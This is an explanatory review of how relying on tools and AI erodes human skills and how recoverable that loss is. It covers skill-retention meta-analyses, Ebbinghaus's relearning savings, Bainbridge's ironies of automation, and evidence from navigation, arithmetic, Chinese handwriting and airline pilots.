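# Leading indicators that human capability loss from AI reliance is becoming irreversible

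## What it means to lose a skill to a tool

People who hand a task to a tool often get worse at doing it without the tool. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, a news feature in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, dates concern about this loss to the late nineteenth century, when factory machines took over work that people had done by hand.

Many skills have been lost to tools without much harm. Guns replaced bows, for example, and hardly anyone now needs an archer. AI is a harder case because the people who hand their drafting, diagnosis or programming to it usually remain responsible for the result. They have to notice when the AI is wrong, and somebody has to do the work when it is unavailable. Losing a skill is a small problem if a week of practice restores it, but a large one if restoring it takes longer than the people who need it can wait, a state called practical irreversibility.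 A leading indicator is a measurement that changes early enough before that point for someone to act.

### Capability and output

A person's capability is what they can do without the tool, and it can fall while their output with the tool rises. In a hypothetical example, a claims assessor at an insurance company settles 20 claims a day. The company buys an AI system that reads the files and drafts the decisions, and she now settles 35. Two years later the system fails for a day, and she settles 14, with more errors than before. On her manager's chart of claims settled per day, those two years look like progress. To see the fall from 20 to 14, the manager would have needed her unaided performance, meaning her measured results on a task when AI is not available. Nobody had asked her to work without the system since it arrived.

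Something like this gap can appear within an hour in an experiment. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 American graduates puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order using five logical clues. Everyone worked alone at the start and end. In the 20 minutes between, about two thirds of them could buy hints from a simulated AI that was always right. The researchers used each person's speed in the middle stage, in correctly placed objects per minute, to predict their final speed. The prediction was on average 0.15 too low for people who hadn't bought hints and 0.22 too high for those who had, so an employer who judged the hint-buyers by their assisted work would have overestimated how well they worked alone.

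The experiment is weaker evidence that AI harmed anybody's skill. People who bought hints ended up slower than the rest (3.42 objects per minute against 3.86), but people who find the puzzles hard may buy more hints. The experiment randomized only whether hints were available and at what price. Between the first stretch and the last, people without access to hints sped up by 1.95 objects per minute and people with cheap hints by 1.32, a difference that passes only a lenient statistical test. Since both groups improved, any harm from cheap hints was that people learned less than they otherwise would have.

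Outside the laboratory, too, people working with AI are often more capable than they were alone, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). The evidence that they become less capable without it is weaker, consisting of small or correlational findings, a parallel with aviation and one disputed study of colonoscopy.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Deskilling is the decline of a skill a person already had. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool does the work that would have taught it. Mis-skilling is learning a wrong habit from faulty AI output. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, credits the physicians Berzin and Topol with introducing the three risks together. Much of the writing on them concerns doctors, but the definitions apply to other professions too. A lawyer who drafted good contracts for ten years and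 now struggles to draft one without AI has deskilled. A trainee in the same office who has only ever edited AI drafts may never have learned to write one. A colleague who has learned a mistaken reading of a clause from an AI system may draft quickly and confidently but repeat the mistake, even when working without the system.

The lawyer and the trainee might get the same poor mark on the same unaided test, but the lawyer has probably retained much of the skill even though she cannot currently recall it, while the trainee never learned it. Greengrass predicts that, with practice, someone who once had a skill should regain it faster than someone new to it would learn it. Psychologists call this advantage savings, meaning the share of the original learning effort that a person is spared the second time. The prediction draws on general research into memory and has not yet been tested on professionals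 who use AI. If it holds, an office whose staff fail an unaided test would also need to know what they could do before in order to tell whether they need a refresher course or several years of apprenticeship.

That makes old records valuable, and it helps resolve a disagreement about how easy deskilling is to spot. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, rates deskilling as the most visible of the three failures because earlier assessments exist for comparison. It also rates deskilling as the simplest to treat in principle, by bringing back the practice that AI displaced. But Jacob Sherson, who directs a centre for human-AI work at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that deskilling will be "visible only in hindsight". Who is right depends largely on whether anyone repeats the assessment with the AI switched off. The insurance company in the example had her old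 figure of 20 claims a day but never made the comparison.

Never-skilling can affect experienced professionals as well as beginners. Doctors recognise diseases partly through illness scripts, which are mental outlines of how a disease usually presents. A senior physician who meets an unfamiliar disease has no script for it and is a novice in that case. If an AI system names the disease before the physician has weighed the alternatives, the script may never form. Greengrass offers a proposition for future studies to test, that clinicians may ask for the most help in the unfamiliar cases that would have taught them the most.

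Some changes in skill fit none of these headings. The framework in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* also includes augmentation, where AI takes over data gathering and leaves doctors more attention for hard judgements, and restructuring, where the core of the job moves from remembering facts to checking the AI's work. A doctor whose job has been restructured may have lost one capability and gained another. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, argues that because medicine is regrouping patients by molecular markers and predicted risk, a physician can keep every skill and still find that it no longer fits how diseases are defined. Practising the old task without AI would not help that physician.

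### Delegation and dependence

Delegation means handing a task, or part of one, to AI. Dependence means being unable or unwilling to do the task acceptably without AI. Parasuraman and Riley made a similar distinction long before chatbots, in a review of how people use automated systems. They defined use as voluntarily switching automation on or off, and misuse as overreliance on it, which can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions.

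Delegation is fairly easy to count. In a July survey of 1,106 employed American adults, conducted by Ipsos (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, respondents said they had used 66% of the AI outputs in their work unchanged or with minor edits, and had heavily reworked or redone 5%. But a worker who leaves a draft unchanged may have checked every line or none, and in either case we can't tell whether that worker could have written it. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports from a Gallup survey that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing than before they had AI, though most notice no change in mental effort. Less time writing means less practice, but we can't tell from a survey of habits whether it is too little to maintain the skill.

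Heavy use of AI, then, doesn't prove that someone has lost a skill or depends on the tool. A translator who gives nine in ten documents to AI and translates the tenth by hand may stay as good as ever, while a colleague who uses AI only for difficult passages might lose more skill despite delegating far less. Dependence and loss can also occur separately. One programmer may be able to work without AI but refuse to, and another may have lost some skill but still do acceptable work alone.

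The puzzle experiment supports this on a small scale. Wu and colleagues recorded how often each person asked for hints and what share of the time on each puzzle they spent thinking alone before the first request. People who spent a larger share of the time thinking alone improved more. Once the researchers accounted for that and for starting ability, the number of requests made no discernible difference. People chose their own habits, so this is a correlation. In the experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants who received feedback on their own thinking while using an AI assistant later scored close to the group that had never had AI, but not better. The feedback may therefore have prevented a loss of skill without producing an additional gain.

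*AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as cumulative. Each decision to hand a task to a tool may be reasonable, even efficient, but together these decisions wear away the skill. This makes delegation hard to judge for the person doing it, who may not find any one point at which she should have refused.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why this matters for safety is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial control rooms, where operators keep a continuous process running steadily. Bainbridge points out that designers automate the parts of the job they can specify and leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it goes wrong.

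However, the routine work was also how operators practiced. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills, especially fine timing, deteriorate without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may now control the process no better than a beginner. Operators' knowledge of the plant also declines, because people recall well what they recall often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by acting on it and seeing what happens.

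In an emergency, the operator takes over because something is wrong with the process, so the usual actions may not work and the job demands more skill than an ordinary shift would. The operator also lacks a clear picture of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators in manually run plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

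These steps lead to the paper's best-known conclusion, that operators need more skill after automation but get less practice, because they are left with the rare, hard cases. As automation improves, those cases become rarer and operators practise even less, so the most reliable systems may need the greatest spending on operator training. Closer monitoring doesn't solve the problem, because even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, and no one can check in real time a computer that decides faster than people do.

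Bainbridge's argument applies only where a human is the fallback, a condition that summaries tend to omit. If a plant can shut itself down simply and cheaply, she would let it. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. For the remaining cases, she recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on simulators, which cannot rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen. She cited studies for several steps in her argument but did not estimate how fast operators lose their skill.

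*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own and ask a person to approve some of them. It argues that users face so many approval requests that they stop reading closely, and that with long use they lose the expertise they would need to object. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation. The reasoning also fits agents less well than control rooms, because someone reviewing an AI-drafted contract, for example, can usually take an afternoon or ask a colleague, while a plant operator may have only minutes.

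The quantity of AI output reduces that advantage. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only agents in interactive use. Output per person rose, including code, sales per representative and contracts processed. Yet even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a human. Few employers have gone as far as Anthropic, but people's time has become the main limit on work there, which gives them an obvious reason to approve things quickly.

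### Person, organisation and population

Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated systems of 1983, monitored by people who had once run plants by hand, were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. A plant could thus seem safe until its veterans retired, when the trouble would start. To describe such a case, one has to say whose capability is at stake.

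A person has a capability if they can do the task without the tool. An organisation has it if it can do the task without the tool, using the people, records and equipment it can call on. A population, such as a profession or a country, has it if enough people can do the task without the tool and enough new people are learning to.

An individual, an organisation or a profession can lose a capability while the others keep it. Suppose most radiologists at a hospital can no longer read a difficult scan without AI, but four still practise doing so and can cover the urgent cases. Many individuals have lost the skill, but the hospital still has it for urgent work. If a publisher closes its translation department and relies on AI, the publisher loses the capability, but the translators keep their skill and another firm may hire them. The publisher can rebuild the capability as long as there are translators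 to hire. Now suppose every firm keeps enough skilled staff but none takes on beginners. An employer who tests the staff's unaided performance every year finds no decline, but if firms never resume hiring beginners, the profession will lose the skill when its last members retire.

Late in 2026 there are signs of pressure on the supply of future experts. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. At Anthropic itself, Wilmers and colleagues found that junior posts made up a smaller share of technical hiring than before, and that hiring managers gave more weight to autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Communications of the ACM that AI often makes senior engineers faster while undercutting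 the younger ones, who would have learned by working alongside them. Hiring figures don't measure skill, and a firm can hire fewer juniors for reasons unrelated to AI. But a company that keeps its experienced staff and stops hiring their eventual replacements can do well on tests of its present capability for years while the supply of people who could take over shrinks.

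## How quickly unused skills fade and return

Since the 1880s, psychologists have measured how quickly unused skills fade and return, mostly on simple tasks and mostly before AI could do much of people's work. Their results are still the best starting point for estimating how long a skill lasts once a tool takes over the task.

### The retention curve

A retention curve plots how much of a skill people retain against the time since they last practised it. Researchers train a group on a task, score them at the end of training, and score them again after a period without practice (the retention interval).

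One experimenter counts errors and another counts seconds, so a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, needs a common unit. The usual one is an effect size called Cohen's d:

d = (average score after the break − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the average. If trainees finish a course with an average of 70 points and a standard deviation of 10, and average 60 a year later, d is −1. If scores follow a bell curve, an average trainee now does as well as someone at the 16th percentile did when training ended, and a trainee who was at the 90th percentile has slipped to about the 61st.

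For many years the standard reference was a meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues (1998), with 189 data points from 53 articles. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, summarises its result as almost no loss within a day and a loss of 1.4 standard deviations (d = −1.4) after a year or more without use. The loss did not grow steadily in between, averaging about 1.5 standard deviations in the second week but only 0.65 between one and three months. Skills don't recover through disuse, so the studies with short and long breaks probably used different tasks. About half the data came from breaks of a week or less. The figure for more than a year rested on three data points, and Tatel's table of the same results lists it as −1.27 rather than −1.4.

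Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, used far more data, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. They also treated time as continuous instead of sorting studies into bins, which let them estimate a monthly rate of loss. The table below gives their main results in standard deviations. The gains from training and the time people take to lose them entirely come from Tatel's dissertation, which used nearly the same data.

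| Performance measure | Gain from training | Added loss per month | Half the gain lost | All the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.49 | 0.08 | 6.5 months | about 15 months |
| Speed | 1.89 | 0.06 | 13 months | about 27 months |
| Both combined | 2.47 | 0.06 | 11 months | about 30 months |

The fitted line for accuracy starts at a loss of 0.25 and rises by 0.08 a month. After six and a half months the loss is 0.77, about half of what people gained in training. Speed seems to last twice as long, partly because training improved it more. The monthly rates of loss for speed and accuracy are too close to tell apart with these data.

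These dates are averages with a lot of variation around them. Time since training explained only 14% of the variation in accuracy and 5% of the variation in speed, so a manager could not use the table to predict when a particular employee will need a refresher. The later dates are especially uncertain because, of the 493 retention intervals in Tatel's main analysis, only 29 were longer than six months and only 14 were longer than a year.

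The figures also cover only skills with a motor component. Tatel counted a skill if it ended in a physical action, such as putting a golf ball or inserting a breathing tube, but not if it meant reciting the steps of a procedure or taking a multiple-choice test. We can't carry the figures over to drafting a contract or working out a diagnosis, and it isn't clear whether they would be too high or too low. People in the 1998 data lost more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (1.15 standard deviations against 0.75), but this is weak evidence that desk work fades faster, because the cognitive tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, which has little in common with legal work.

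### What speeds or slows the loss

How well someone first learned a skill strongly affects how well they perform it after a break. Gawron's *The Doing* (2019), which reviews several decades of research, much of it military, quotes three reviewers from the 1970s who all reached this conclusion. One of them, Prophet, added that the amount people lose depends mainly on the length of the break and hardly at all on their starting level. On that account, an expert and a novice lose about the same amount over the same break, and the expert remains better only because they started out better.

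Other experiments in Gawron's review gave less consistent results. On simulated space missions, people who had trained for 60 trials lost twice as much as those who had trained for 120. But when tracking a moving target, people with eight hours of practice did no better after two years than people with one hour. Tatel tested whether the amount of training changed the monthly rate of loss and reported only that the results "were not illuminating". Better training clearly gives people a higher starting point, but nobody has settled whether it also slows the loss.

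Tatel notes that most people finish training before a skill becomes automatic, so experienced professionals, such as surgeons with twenty years of practice, fall outside the range of most of these studies. They may well lose skill more slowly than the table suggests, but this can't be confirmed from the table.

How quickly a skill fades also depends on the kind of task. In a 1972 experiment that Gawron describes, Sitterley and Berge had people fly a simulated spacecraft from launch to orbit and carry out emergency procedures. Their continuous control of the craft held up fairly well for three months, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated badly after one. Tatel's larger dataset only weakly supports this distinction between continuous tasks and procedures. Continuous tasks held up better when the score combined speed and accuracy, but there was no difference for accuracy alone. Many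 real jobs also mix the two. A surgeon, for example, follows fixed steps while constantly adjusting to what is happening.

In Tatel's data, complicated skills faded more slowly than simple ones, and skills for real-world tasks faded more slowly than skills for artificial laboratory tasks. This may be because people have to put more effort into learning a complicated task and so learn it more thoroughly. But the real-world tasks were also the more complicated ones, and Tatel could not tell which feature mattered. The finding is mildly good news for professional work, though the most complicated tasks in the data were mostly medical and dental procedures.

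The finding most relevant to AI reliance is that people's accuracy fell more slowly when they had a few chances to perform the task during the break. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations a month, which is large compared with the average loss of 0.08. Practice had no clear benefit for speed. Because the comparison is between studies, other differences between them may account for some of the effect. It still supports the earlier suggestion that a translator can keep much of the skill by doing one document in ten by hand.

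Most people who use AI for a task still do part of the work themselves, such as reading, correcting and rewriting drafts. It is uncertain whether practising part of a task preserves the skill of doing all of it. Gawron describes experiments from 1963 in which Naylor and colleagues had people rehearse either a whole task or parts of it. Rehearsing the whole worked better for a tracking task, while rehearsing parts worked better for a task made up of fixed steps. Nobody in either case rehearsed by checking a machine's attempt, as people who edit AI drafts do.

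### Relearning savings

A retention curve shows how far performance has dropped but not how hard it would be to restore. For that, Hermann Ebbinghaus, the German psychologist who ran the first rigorous experiments on forgetting, introduced a different measure in 1885. He timed himself learning lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and timed himself learning the same lists again. From the two times he calculated his savings, the share of effort spared:

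savings = (original effort − relearning effort) ÷ original effort

If someone needed 40 hours to learn a task and needs 10 hours to relearn it, the savings are (40 − 10) ÷ 40, or 75%. Savings of 100% mean that no relearning is needed, and savings of zero mean that relearning takes as long as the original learning did.

Ebbinghaus's savings were 58% after about 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after a month. Most of the forgetting happened on the first day, and little happened after the first week. Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*. Dros spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists, and the resulting curve looked much like the original except at the end, where savings after 31 days were only 4%. The two people in an earlier German replication had saved 20% and 26%. Dros had learned all the lists for the longest interval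 early in the experiment, which may explain some of the difference, but long-term savings can evidently vary widely even on one very simple task.

*Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022) sets out to prove that savings equal the fraction of a memory that has survived, however much the person learned to begin with. An ordinary test score doesn't have this property. Savings have it if each hour of study adds the same amount to the strength of the memory, say one unit. Someone who studies for 40 hours then has 40 units. If three quarters survive a year without practice, 30 units are left and 10 more hours will restore the rest, so the savings are 75%. Someone who aimed at a lower standard and stopped after 20 hours would keep 15 units and need 5 more hours, so the savings would also be 75%.

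The proof depends on the assumption that every hour counts equally. This fits Ebbinghaus's syllables very well. Murre and Chessa used it to predict how long he would take to relearn lists he had repeated 0 to 64 times the day before, and the prediction accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The assumption fits most skills less well, because people tend to improve quickly at first and then slowly. A typist might gain more in the first ten hours than in the next thirty. If relearning follows the same path, even a small drop from peak performance could take many hours to reverse, and a test score would understate the problem.

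People also get better at an experiment's learning tasks with practice. Someone who relearns a list quickly may remember it, or may just have become good at memorising lists. A careful study needs to compare relearning the old list with learning a new one.

### Skills and knowledge after decades

Researchers who have measured relearning directly have usually found that it takes much less practice than the original learning. Tatel recounts early twentieth-century experiments in which several researchers used themselves as subjects. One, named Hill, learned to type over five months of daily practice, then tested how quickly the skill came back after 25 years and again after 50, when Hill was over 80. The subjects' first attempts after a break were usually below their old standard, but they regained it in less time than they had first taken to reach it. A 1972 review by Gardlin and Sitterley,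 quoted by Gawron, reported that people typically regained their final training level in fewer than half as many trials as the original training took. In the spacecraft experiment, people who had not practiced during the break improved after a single warm-up session and were proficient again after five.

*Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) includes the comparison with new material that older experiments often lacked. In 1998 and 1999, co-author Denis Cousineau spent 74 one-hour sessions searching displays for particular unfamiliar shapes. Cousineau tried the task again 22 years later, having seen the shapes occasionally but never practised the search. Response times started at about the level of the twelfth original session and quickly approached the old best. The extra time needed for each additional shape in the display was immediately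 close to its level at the end of the original training. Cousineau had to learn the search afresh with a new set of shapes, so most of the advantage came from what Cousineau had learned about the original shapes, and only some from general familiarity with the task.

In the other case, Richard Atkinson memorised lists of adjectives for a dissertation in 1954 and, 67 years later, relearned two lists drawn from the same words. Half of each list was in the original order and half was scrambled, and Atkinson did not recognise any of the words as coming from the dissertation. Atkinson got an average of 2.9 words right in the original order and 1.6 in the scrambled order. Maxcey and colleagues acknowledge that this could be chance, since they tested one person on two lists. If the difference is real, relearning drew on a memory that Atkinson was unaware of.

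Larger studies of knowledge from school point the same way, though they measure what people still know, not how quickly they relearn it. Bahrick (1984), in *Semantic memory content in permastore*, tested 733 people who had studied Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier. Most had hardly used it since, but those who had originally learned more tended to know more throughout the 50 years. Macmillan's *The forgetting curve for Spanish learned in school*, a textbook chart of Bahrick's vocabulary results, shows that people three years out of a course remembered much less than those who had just finished, but only a little more than those who had studied decades earlier. *Ask the Cognitive Scientist*, an American Federation of Teachers column, reports similar figures for other course material. People recognised concepts and names with 80% accuracy after three months and 65% after three years,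 with little further decline.

This levelling off is hard to reconcile with Tatel's straight line, which implies that people lose everything they gained in training within two and a half years. The results differ partly because Tatel had almost no data beyond two years and left out two studies, with intervals of five and ten years, that would have distorted the line. The tests also differ. Picking out the meaning of a Spanish word is much easier than holding a conversation, and someone could keep the first ability for decades after losing the second. Bahrick's results are good evidence that knowledge can survive disuse, but weaker evidence that people could use it immediately.

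### When the test is also practice

Fast relearning makes skill loss hard to measure, because a test gives people a chance to practise. Tatel gives the example of a golfer who takes ten putts after a long break. The first misses by more than two feet and the other nine stop within six inches of the hole. The average looks excellent, but only the first putt measured the effect of the break.

Many researchers report only such averages. Ackerman and Tatel (2024) warn in *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* that this hides decay. They trained 150 people on two air traffic control tasks and two versions of a memory-search task, then retested them a month later. Different ways of measuring and analysing the same performances led to different conclusions about how much skill people had lost, especially while they were relearning the tasks.

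This has probably affected the published record. Of the 1,352 effect sizes in Tatel's dissertation, 378 showed people performing better after the break than before it. Most of those came from breaks of a week or less, when people may still have been learning, but 122 came from longer ones. So many groups are unlikely to have improved without practice. Tatel gives relearning during the test as one explanation. Another is that some people worked faster but less accurately, or the reverse, and so seemed to improve on whichever of the two the researchers reported. Both explanations imply that the true losses are larger than those in the table above.

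Repeated testing has a similar effect over longer periods. If a hospital tests the same ten doctors without AI every month, the tests may help keep those ten in practice, and their scores will then be a poor guide to the skills of untested colleagues. Tatel recommends testing a separate group each time, so that nobody has had practice from an earlier test.

In an emergency, the first attempt after a long break may be all that counts. A nurse who hasn't performed CPR for two years may do it well by the fifth minute, but the patient needs good compressions from the start. For work that can wait a few days, such as drafting a contract, how quickly someone improves over the next several attempts is more informative than the first attempt.

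A low score on a first unaided test shows that a person can't do the task well today, not that the skill is gone. Two programmers might both fail after two years of relying on AI, but one might be back to normal after a week's practice while the other needs months. To tell them apart, an employer would have to let them practise and measure how quickly they improve, ideally comparing this with how long they originally took to learn the skill. Few employers have a record of that, but they could compare the programmers with beginners learning the same task.

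Recovery can be slow even when savings are high. With savings of 75%, a skill that took 4,000 hours to learn takes another 1,000 to relearn, or about six months of full-time practice.

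## What happened to navigation, arithmetic, handwriting and flying

Nobody has relied on an AI chatbot for twenty years yet, but many people have relied on satellite navigation, calculators, phonetic keyboards or autopilots for that long. Research on those tools gives some idea of which parts of a skill survive, although few researchers followed the same people over time.

### Navigation

A satellite navigation system (GPS) selects the route and tracks the car's position, so the driver only follows instructions. People who find their own way may remember a sequence of turns, such as left at the church, or build a mental map of where landmarks are relative to one another. Following GPS directions is much like remembering turns and gives little practice at making mental maps.

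Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in two virtual mazes without guidance (*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, 2020). In one maze, twelve paths led away from a central platform, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the background. Participants saw the paths two at a time and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then regrouped the paths into new pairs. This would tend to mislead someone who had learned, for example, to go left on seeing the pyramids, but not someone who knew where the correct path lay among the landmarks. After navigating the other maze, participants drew a map of it.

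Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on the first trial with regrouped paths, drew poorer maps and noticed fewer landmarks. The correlations were between −0.20 and −0.26, so GPS hours accounted for only about 4% to 7% of the differences between drivers on these measures. Drivers with more GPS hours learned the mazes about as quickly as the others.

Even a strong correlation would be poor evidence that GPS caused the difference, because people who get lost easily have more reason to use it. Dahmani and Bohbot think this explanation is unlikely, since drivers with more GPS hours did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. But those ratings did not reliably reflect ability. They were unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned the paths faster but made more mistakes once the paths changed. Poor navigators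 could therefore have used GPS heavily without reporting a poor sense of direction.

About three years later, the researchers retested 13 of the 50 drivers. This is better evidence because it compares each person with their earlier self. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on three of the eleven measures, including map drawing, and the correlations were larger than in the main study, up to −0.68. But with 13 people and eleven measures, some large correlations could easily arise by chance. The results also didn't match the main study well. The first regrouped trial was related to GPS use in the main study but not in the follow-up, while the second was related to it only in the follow-up. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against strong conclusions.

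Later research has not settled the question. *How is GPS used?* lists several studies in which people who depended more on GPS were worse at learning the layout of new places but were also more anxious about finding their way, which could itself lead people to use GPS. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, healthy older people who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower but navigated no worse when tested. One explanation in the study is that they had developed their spatial skills before GPS became common. If so, the risk may be greater for people who have never had to navigate without it.

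There is better evidence for a smaller effect, which is that people learn less about a particular route when GPS guides them. Dahmani and Bohbot describe an experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues in which people walked six routes. Those guided by GPS were worse at pointing back to the start and sketching the route than those who had first walked it with a guide. This doesn't show that they had lost the ability to learn routes. The US Navy has gone back to teaching celestial navigation, but none of these studies of ordinary navigators tested whether heavy GPS users improve when they practise without it.

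### Arithmetic

Calculators replaced written procedures such as long division. Most of the research concerns schoolchildren, so it bears more on never-skilling than on deskilling.

*Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) pooled 79 research reports. Average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally did at least as well with pencil and paper as pupils who had not used them, except in fourth grade, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels in Precollege Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2003) pooled 54 studies. Pupils gained most clearly when they could also use calculators in the test, which measures performance with the tool. When the test excluded calculators, the results were mixed but showed no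 overall harm. Pupils in these studies still had mathematics lessons, so the results don't show what happens when a calculator replaces practice altogether.

Dutch national assessments show that between 1987 and 2004, pupils at the end of primary school became worse at written arithmetic with large numbers, although they improved at estimation. *Solution Strategies and Achievement in Dutch Complex Arithmetic* (Hickendorff et al., 2009) examined how pupils tackled division problems in 1997 and 2004. Fewer used traditional long division in 2004, and more gave an answer without written working, which was less accurate. Accuracy also fell among pupils who used the same method. But Dutch schools had changed how they taught arithmetic, putting more weight on estimation and informal methods and less on standard procedures, and the assessments can't separate the effect of that change from the effect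 of calculators.

In a later experiment, *Individual Differences in Strategy Use on Division Problems* (Hickendorff and colleagues, 2010), 362 pupils did division problems twice, first choosing whether to write anything down and then being required to. Pupils who had worked in their heads tended to do better when they had to write. Some of the poor performance therefore came from the method pupils chose, and telling them to write down their work could improve it without reteaching. An employer who tests staff without AI might see something similar if the staff still know how to make notes and check their work but have stopped doing so.

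### Handwriting

To write a Chinese character by hand, a person has to remember its strokes and how they fit together. Knowing how it sounds helps only a little. Many characters contain a component that hints at the pronunciation, but *A stroke-level large-scale database of Chinese character handwriting* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hint is right only about 30% of the time. Most people in mainland China type by entering the pronunciation in Latin letters, a system called pinyin, and picking the character from a menu. This gives them practice at recognising characters but not at producing them. Being unable to write a character that one knows and can recognise is called character amnesia.

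In surveys, large majorities report trouble writing characters, but someone who forgets one character a year could truthfully say the same. eCampus News' *Wired youth forget how to write in China and Japan* (2010) reports a poll in which 83% of 2,072 people admitted to having this trouble, and in a 2013 survey of 2,517 people the figure was 98.8%. *Reassessing the Evidence of Chinese “Character Amnesia”* (Almog, 2018) argues that most of the empirical support offered for character amnesia is unreliable or invalid.

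Character amnesia looks milder in dictation tests. *Character amnesia in Chinese handwriting* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that university students had the problem with about 42% of the characters tested but in only about 6% of attempts, so most of the affected characters caused trouble only occasionally.

It is also unclear how much of that 6% comes from typing. Xu, Langsford and colleagues (2026), in *A 30-item Test for Assessing Chinese Character Amnesia in Child Handwriters*, used dictation results from 40 fifth-graders who each attempted 800 characters. Each child heard a prompt such as "the *qi* in *xiaqi*" (playing chess), wrote the character, saw the correct version, and reported whether they had written it correctly, had known the character but forgotten how to write it, or had not understood the prompt. Helpers checked the handwriting, and the researchers dropped three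 children whose reports were often wrong. The rest forgot about 4% of the characters on average, and the worst forgot 13%. The children had learned all the characters at school, where pupils still mostly write by hand, so people evidently forget some characters even without decades of typing. Language Log's *Character amnesia yet again* describes a Harvard professor who often forgot characters at the blackboard more than half a century ago, before computers were common. That is only an anecdote, and measuring how much worse people have become would require dictation scores from the same period.

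*Tip-of-the-Pen Effect in Chinese Written Production* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, reports that people who type more and write less by hand forget more characters. People who read more forget fewer. The way people type may also matter, because some keyboard systems have users enter a character's visible parts instead of its sound. *Differential impacts of different keyboard inputting methods on reading and writing skills* (Siok and Liu, 2018) tested 200 students in Hong Kong and found that those who typed by shape did better at reading and dictation than those who typed by sound, after allowing for age, typing skill and earlier language results. This fits the idea that people keep the skills a tool still requires them to use. But typing by shape requires a good knowledge of characters, so students who already had that knowledge may have been more likely to choose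 it.

An experiment with school classes partly contradicts the idea that typing by sound causes character amnesia. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Chinese character practice*, taught 30 rare characters to two classes of sixth-graders, then randomly assigned the classes to practise once a week for six weeks, either by hand or with pinyin. A week after the practice ended, the handwriting class was better at writing characters the children had not mastered before practising. For characters they had already mastered, the two methods worked equally well. Three months later, the classes did not differ on either set. The researchers conclude that typing by sound may not itself cause character amnesia, and that people may forget characters they have neither written nor typed for a long time.

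The experiment compared only two classes, so differences other than the type of practice could have affected the result, and six weeks of deliberate revision is very different from twenty years of ordinary typing. Still, it suggests that a tool can be worse for someone learning a skill than for someone maintaining it. None of these studies measured how much practice adults with character amnesia would need to write fluently again.

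### Flying

An airliner's automation divides the pilot's job into parts that can be tested separately. The autopilot moves the controls. The flight director shows a pilot who is flying by hand which movements to make. The flight management computer follows the route, and an alerting system identifies faults in the instruments.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulator test of 16 working Boeing 747 pilots with these systems switched off. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours each on average, mostly in automated aircraft. Another pilot sat beside them and did routine tasks on request but offered no advice. The table below shows how often the tested pilots made significant errors when they had to do the work themselves.

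| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Staying on course while arriving | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Holding the assigned altitude while arriving | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Flying to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Being in the right place to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Flying the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |
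| Checking a faulty altimeter against others | 5 of 16 pilots did not |
| Checking a faulty heading indicator against others | 6 of 16 pilots did not |

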